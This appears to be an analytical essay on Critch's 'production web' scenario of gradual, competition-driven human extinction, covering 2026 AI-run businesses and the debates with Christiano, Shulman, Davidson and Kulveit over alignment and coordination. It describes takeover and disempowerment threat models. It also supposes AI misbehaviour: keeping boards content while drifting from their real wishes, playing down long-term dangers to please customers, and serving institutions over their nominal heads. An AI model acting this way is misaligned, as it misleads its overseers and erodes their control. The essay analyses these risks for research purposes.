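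In October 2024 Critch restated the scenario as "extinction by industrial dehumanization". Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, put the chance that humanity survives the development of AI at about 15%. He gave a 35% chance of extinction after losing control of one of the first generally capable systems, and a further 50% chance of extinction through the slower industrial route. He thought the industrial route would most likely pass the point of no return in the 2030s and end with the last deaths in the 2040s. On these numbers, if humanity survives the first danger, it has about a three-in-four chance of succumbing to the second. These are personal forecasts with no published model behind them.

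The new version divides industry into a machine economy, such as mining, construction and freight, and a human economy, such as healthcare, farming and education. The machine economy grows while the human one shrinks. The new version also adds a motive that the 2021 stories did not depend on. Critch expects 1–10% of people to tolerate humanity's replacement, out of selfishness, short-sightedness, dislike of humanity or love for AI, and to gain power as the process goes on. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, already felt this way. AI that obeyed such people would not prevent humanity's replacement.

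Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, so that powerful businesses have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. He had founded a healthcare company partly for this reason. This is more concrete than anything in the 2021 post, but countries would have to protect those industries permanently against more profitable uses of the same resources. The slow extinction he describes might also never have time to happen, because technology that could run a whole economy without people would probably offer quicker ways to kill everyone, by design or by accident.

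### The early stages in 2026

The opening of version 1b now resembles reported practice at Anthropic. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. The Decoder reported a figure of over 80% for production code in mid-2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic is not a typical company, though. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, only 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, and the share had not risen. One might expect a higher share if automated firms were already driving out the rest. But profit is an imperfect test, because firms that all cut costs at once may have to pass the savings on to customers.

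A few businesses have come closer to version 1a. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and came close to succeeding, but failed in some curious ways. In a second phase it reliably found stock and set profitable prices, but Anthropic found that staff could still exploit its eagerness to please. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs, which had set up the shop with Anthropic, had moved on to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. At one of its San Francisco stores, an AI agent named Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

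Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, went further and bought three small online businesses for Steve-001, its network of agents, to run. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that monthly revenue had risen 127.7% at one and was still 3% below its starting level at another, while the third was too new to judge. When two agents kept passing the same task back and forth, Steve changed its own rules to prevent a repeat. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Any workers at the acquired businesses were to get a "generous departure package", much like the workers in Critch's story.

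AI agents have also traded successfully with each other on a tiny scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, a weaker model represented some of the people. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. The board members in Critch's story can't tell how well the machines are serving them either, on a much larger scale.

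The evidence fits least well at the payments stage. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) studied x402, a system that lets software pay for online services without human approval. It had handled about $52.7 million since May 2025. Removing transactions that did not look like real commerce left $25.6 million. Hodge estimated that AI agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Almost all the money moved in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar. McKinsey's *Stablecoins find their niche* estimates that stablecoins made up 0.02% of global payments in 2025.

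These payments are also easier to see than those in version 1a, because anyone can read the public ledger. But the ledger doesn't show who is responsible for a payment, or whether the payer is an AI agent or a simple script. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), agents have protocols for reaching a service, paying for it and checking another agent's identity, but none for deciding who gets a resource that many agents want.

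None of these examples is a closed loop. The shops sell to human customers, the belongings in Anthropic's experiment had human owners, and no group of these businesses could supply its own electricity or steel. The 2026 evidence supports the claim that companies will hand management and engineering to AI when they can, but it is very little evidence about whether the resulting firms would come to trade mainly with one another.

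### Extinction and disempowerment

Critch and Krueger, like the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, treat competition between firms as the driver. But *Gradual Disempowerment* counts a rich society in which people no longer direct anything as an enormous loss, whereas ARCHES explicitly leaves out futures in which people survive without flourishing. Critch and Krueger's argument therefore needs a step that the 2025 argument doesn't, from an economy run without regard for people to one that destroys what they need to survive.

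The earlier texts also leave out many of the intermediate steps. Wages hardly matter in the production web, because the workers leave with generous packages and goods are cheap. Governments appear as regulators who can't keep up. The texts don't discuss how a government's behaviour changes when it no longer needs its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, which is a large part of the 2025 case. Culture gets a few lines in version 1d, where automated news sites publish flattering coverage of the new economy and some religious leaders call it a miracle. Attitudes play a bigger role in Critch's 2024 post, but mainly those of the small minority who would accept being replaced.

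## Would AI that serves its owners faithfully prevent this?

In Critch's production web, the firms' shareholders die along with everyone else. In the comments under his post, several alignment researchers asked how that could happen if the firms' AI did what its owners wanted. If it couldn't, then solving intent alignment would also prevent a slow economic catastrophe. Critch thought it could still happen, and Kulveit and colleagues agreed in 2025. The 2021 exchange was mainly about four questions, and critics of the 2025 argument have since raised all of them again.

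### Are the firms already misaligned?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the stories described an ordinary alignment failure, in which AI doesn't do what its users want. Christiano agreed. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. An aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. And if machines can secure electricity for their factories, they could put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for owners who were running out.

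Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* supports this reading. It describes the firms' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices early in the software boom. Critch said he would have called such firms "imperfectly aligned", but he accepted the term "misaligned".

Critch then offered a more coherent version. An automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, which corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none will hold back alone, and antitrust law makes it hard for them to agree to stop. Critch called this a bargaining failure, in which the parties would all prefer joint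 restraint but fail to agree on it. People lose control even though the AI follows an informed instruction at every step.

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. The number 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about and the losses multiplied, a million decisions would leave almost nothing. But the losses might not multiply. If each decision instead had a separate 0.01% chance of going wrong, about 100 of the million would be bad, and the owners might be able to live with those or correct them.

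Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the automated chief executive was barely aligned. To him, a system that keeps its board content with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants was a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Another commenter suggested that the two men were imagining different scenarios. By this account, the system was only slightly misaligned if a small team could correct it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fitted better if the correction took a large share of the effort that went into training it.

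Researchers could test this on AI that runs real businesses by varying how often the owners review its decisions. After a year, each owner would study the full record and say which decisions they would have approved. If approval stayed high even with a single annual review, boards could review less often to move faster without getting decisions the owners would reject. If approval fell as reviews became rarer, researchers would then look at whether boards that knew this cut the reviews anyway.

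### Who counts as the owner?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025) raises much the same objection to the 2025 argument. Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, thinks the most convincing versions of that argument either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He grants that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he doesn't see how the people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose out too. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technical alignment being solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

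Jan Kulveit had partly answered this six months earlier, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025). He argued that the most capable AI would probably come from a powerful company or a government, so people shouldn't picture it as their faithful representative. Replying to Davidson, he added that such AI would serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. His example was the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the name of a monarch who has little say in how the government spends it.

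A reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up the rest with those examples in mind. This history looks more like an AI takeover of a few countries, followed by surrender in the others. The example shows that an office can keep its formal powers long after losing its real ones, but it is poor evidence that the loss happens without a fight.

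Davidson also asked why the heads of a government wouldn't notice the problem and change the AI's goals. Kulveit answered that AI serving a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. This is a good reason to expect government AI to serve the institution, but a weaker reason to expect the institution to turn against everybody in it.

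### What does it cost to look after people?

Critch expected organisations that pursue only more resources to outcompete those that also pursue something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano thought this would happen too slowly to matter much. In his example, you save 95% of your income and spend the rest on what you value, while everyone else saves 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your share of it has fallen by about half.

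The exact figure depends on how saving turns into growth. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, then while the economy grows 10,000-fold, your wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99, so your share falls to about 69% of where it started. Suppose instead that everyone saves part of their wealth each period and earns the same return on it. If the economy doubles each period, it needs about 13.3 periods to grow 10,000-fold, and your share falls to 0.95/0.99 raised to the power 13.3, or about 58% of where it started. In both cases, you would still be thousands of times richer than when you began.

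The same formulas give very different results for larger costs:

| Your saving rate (others save 99%) | Share left if growth is proportional to saving | Share left if savings earn a return each period |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 58% |
| 80% | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

Christiano thought the real cost was low, because keeping people safe and as well off as they are now requires little. Everything the world produces today would be 0.01% of an economy 10,000 times larger. Taxes also already move far more than a few percent from high savers to low savers. Critch accepted that the long-run cost was tiny but thought the early cost was not. He was right that timing matters, because people's consumption is still most of the economy early on, but he didn't estimate how large the disadvantage would be.

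He did describe how the race might go between two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture within A seeks only power and makes A more productive, but so subtly that the leaders of A and B don't meet to restrain it. Once A threatens B, A's leaders can no longer suppress the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop.

Christiano asked why the power-seekers would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest in future influence. Critch replied that the easiest way to invest would often be to fund or copy the power-seekers. He added that groups with simple, shared values may cooperate better than groups with complicated ones, an idea he took from Wei Dai.

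Christiano then asked for a concrete mechanism. If the United States and China each had an industry that made widgets, he asked, why would the two industries cooperate better than the two countries do? An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose to one that sold them, and selling them would also benefit the United States. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But firms that cared about people could make the same deal, so it doesn't give an advantage to firms that don't. Critch planned to address the confusion in a new post, and the thread ended without a better example.

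The savings calculation also assumes that owners can keep what they own. Davidson relies on a similar assumption. If AI earns no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI earns wages, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. Defenders of the 2025 argument replied that people would then depend more on the state to protect their property. If they lost it, they might starve, like a pensioner who loses a pension and can't earn a living by working.

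Richard Ngo argues more generally in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026) that economists tend to ask what is rational at the margin, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. A tyrant who occasionally executes people for disloyalty can get everyone else to punish dissidents to look loyal. By this standard, someone who lives on dividends could grow richer every year and still be unable to resist a government that decided to take their shares. Readers objected that economists have studied commitments, repeated games and institutions for decades. Christiano's calculation leaves those out, but he said that competition would most obviously do harm through war and insecure property.

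Economists could measure the cost by comparing firms that use equally capable AI but spend different amounts on human approval, wages and other obligations to people. If firms that spent more on people grew almost as fast as the others, Christiano would be right about the economics, and the remaining danger would be theft and war. A gap in growth as large as the one in the table's last row would support Critch.

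### Could a few governments stop it?

Shulman thought governments would step in. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, China had more than $14 trillion, and AI and computing were even more concentrated than GDP. These powers had regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they had avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest enough not to lie about an approaching extermination, leaders would be warned that they too would die. There were few enough major powers to reach an agreement, and they could sacrifice a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. The main exception he saw was a world where AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

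Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom this century at 10% or more. In this scenario, two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such outcomes and governments had begun to press the industry. Critch asked Shulman for a percentage, but Shulman didn't give one. He said the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't.

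Another participant pointed out that honest advisers can be wrong. Two militaries might rely on AI that sincerely recommended hair-trigger threats, and a war could then move too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that AI capable enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast that risk. But leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well at other tasks, and they have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

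Davidson is even more optimistic about the leaders, because there are only a few dozen of them, they will deal with one another repeatedly, and AI can help them reach agreements. At worst, he suggests, they could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates compete, and take control of the resources later. One of the 2025 paper's co-authors replied that cooperation creates gains with no obviously fair way to divide them. Some leaders might also accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI have everything afterwards. Each leader who accepted would make it harder for the others to refuse.

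The most serious problem for the adviser argument comes from Davidson himself, when he tries to strengthen the case he was criticising. He imagines about 20 frontier AI companies in several rival blocs. Their products are accurate about anything users can check but play down long-term dangers, because most customers prefer that to the honest advice they could buy instead. People who still want the truth deploy less AI, and their share of the economy shrinks. This scenario does not require AI that seeks power.

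People who accept that the economy, the state or culture may stop serving them often expect one of the other two to correct it. Kulveit calls this a shell game, because AI reduces the need for people in all three at once.

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because the scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. People interpret a new technology, organise against it and sometimes refuse to use it. He expects that the biggest disruption may come from people's anticipation of advanced AI. This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the 2025 scenario runs. But Kulveit and colleagues explain why strikes and boycotts might stop working, and the conflict that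 Jedlička predicts could also push states to automate their armies sooner.

Shulman's argument relies on governments being able to compel every company at once, so restraint by a single company would be little evidence for or against it. The clearest evidence for Shulman would be the United States and China both adopting a burdensome limit after a credible warning, with each able to verify that the other was complying. If both governments received such a warning and carried on regardless, Critch's estimate would look low.

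### Which research would help more?

Critch argued that companies have strong reasons to make AI do what they want, since they can't sell it otherwise. He expected them to release AI once it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe in a world of competing systems. He therefore wanted more researchers to study bargaining, fairness and cooperation between many AI systems and their owners, though he wasn't asking existing alignment researchers to quit. He said he would change his mind if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems obey them.

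Christiano replied that in Critch's story those companies are trying and failing. He thought alignment research was the easiest way to reduce the disadvantage of keeping human values, and he doubted that technical work on groups of AI systems would add much. He thought aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems that people do, so he preferred to improve existing institutions. Kosoy suggested that people with aligned AI could ask it to design more cooperative AI. Shulman made a similar point and added that the most important coordination problems would probably come earlier, between the people developing AI.

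Davidson extends this reasoning to the 2025 argument. Because the process is gradual, he thinks people will understand it much better once it begins, and can then use AI to respond. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of systems working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed would either make rapid progress or be too misaligned to make much. Kulveit thinks it may be late by then, because weaker AI will already have spread through the institutions that build stronger AI and changed their incentives. The two claims are compatible, since technical alignment could improve quickly while the organisations that decide how to use it get worse.

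Rohin Shah thought Critch's story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either would make it implausible. He guessed that alignment was the better choice of work for most technical researchers, but that a person's own interest in the subject mattered more. Critch agreed about personal interest, but he still wanted to change a field in which, as he saw it, almost everyone concerned about existential risk worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation.

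Researchers could compare the two priorities in a simulated market where AI agents run competing firms that share a limited water supply, and every owner wants the water to last. They would train one set of agents to follow their owners' wishes more faithfully, and give another set better ways to negotiate and enforce limits. If the more faithful agents preserved the water without new rules, that would favour Christiano's priorities. If they depleted it anyway, and stopped only once they could make binding deals, Critch would have the kind of concrete case Christiano asked him for.
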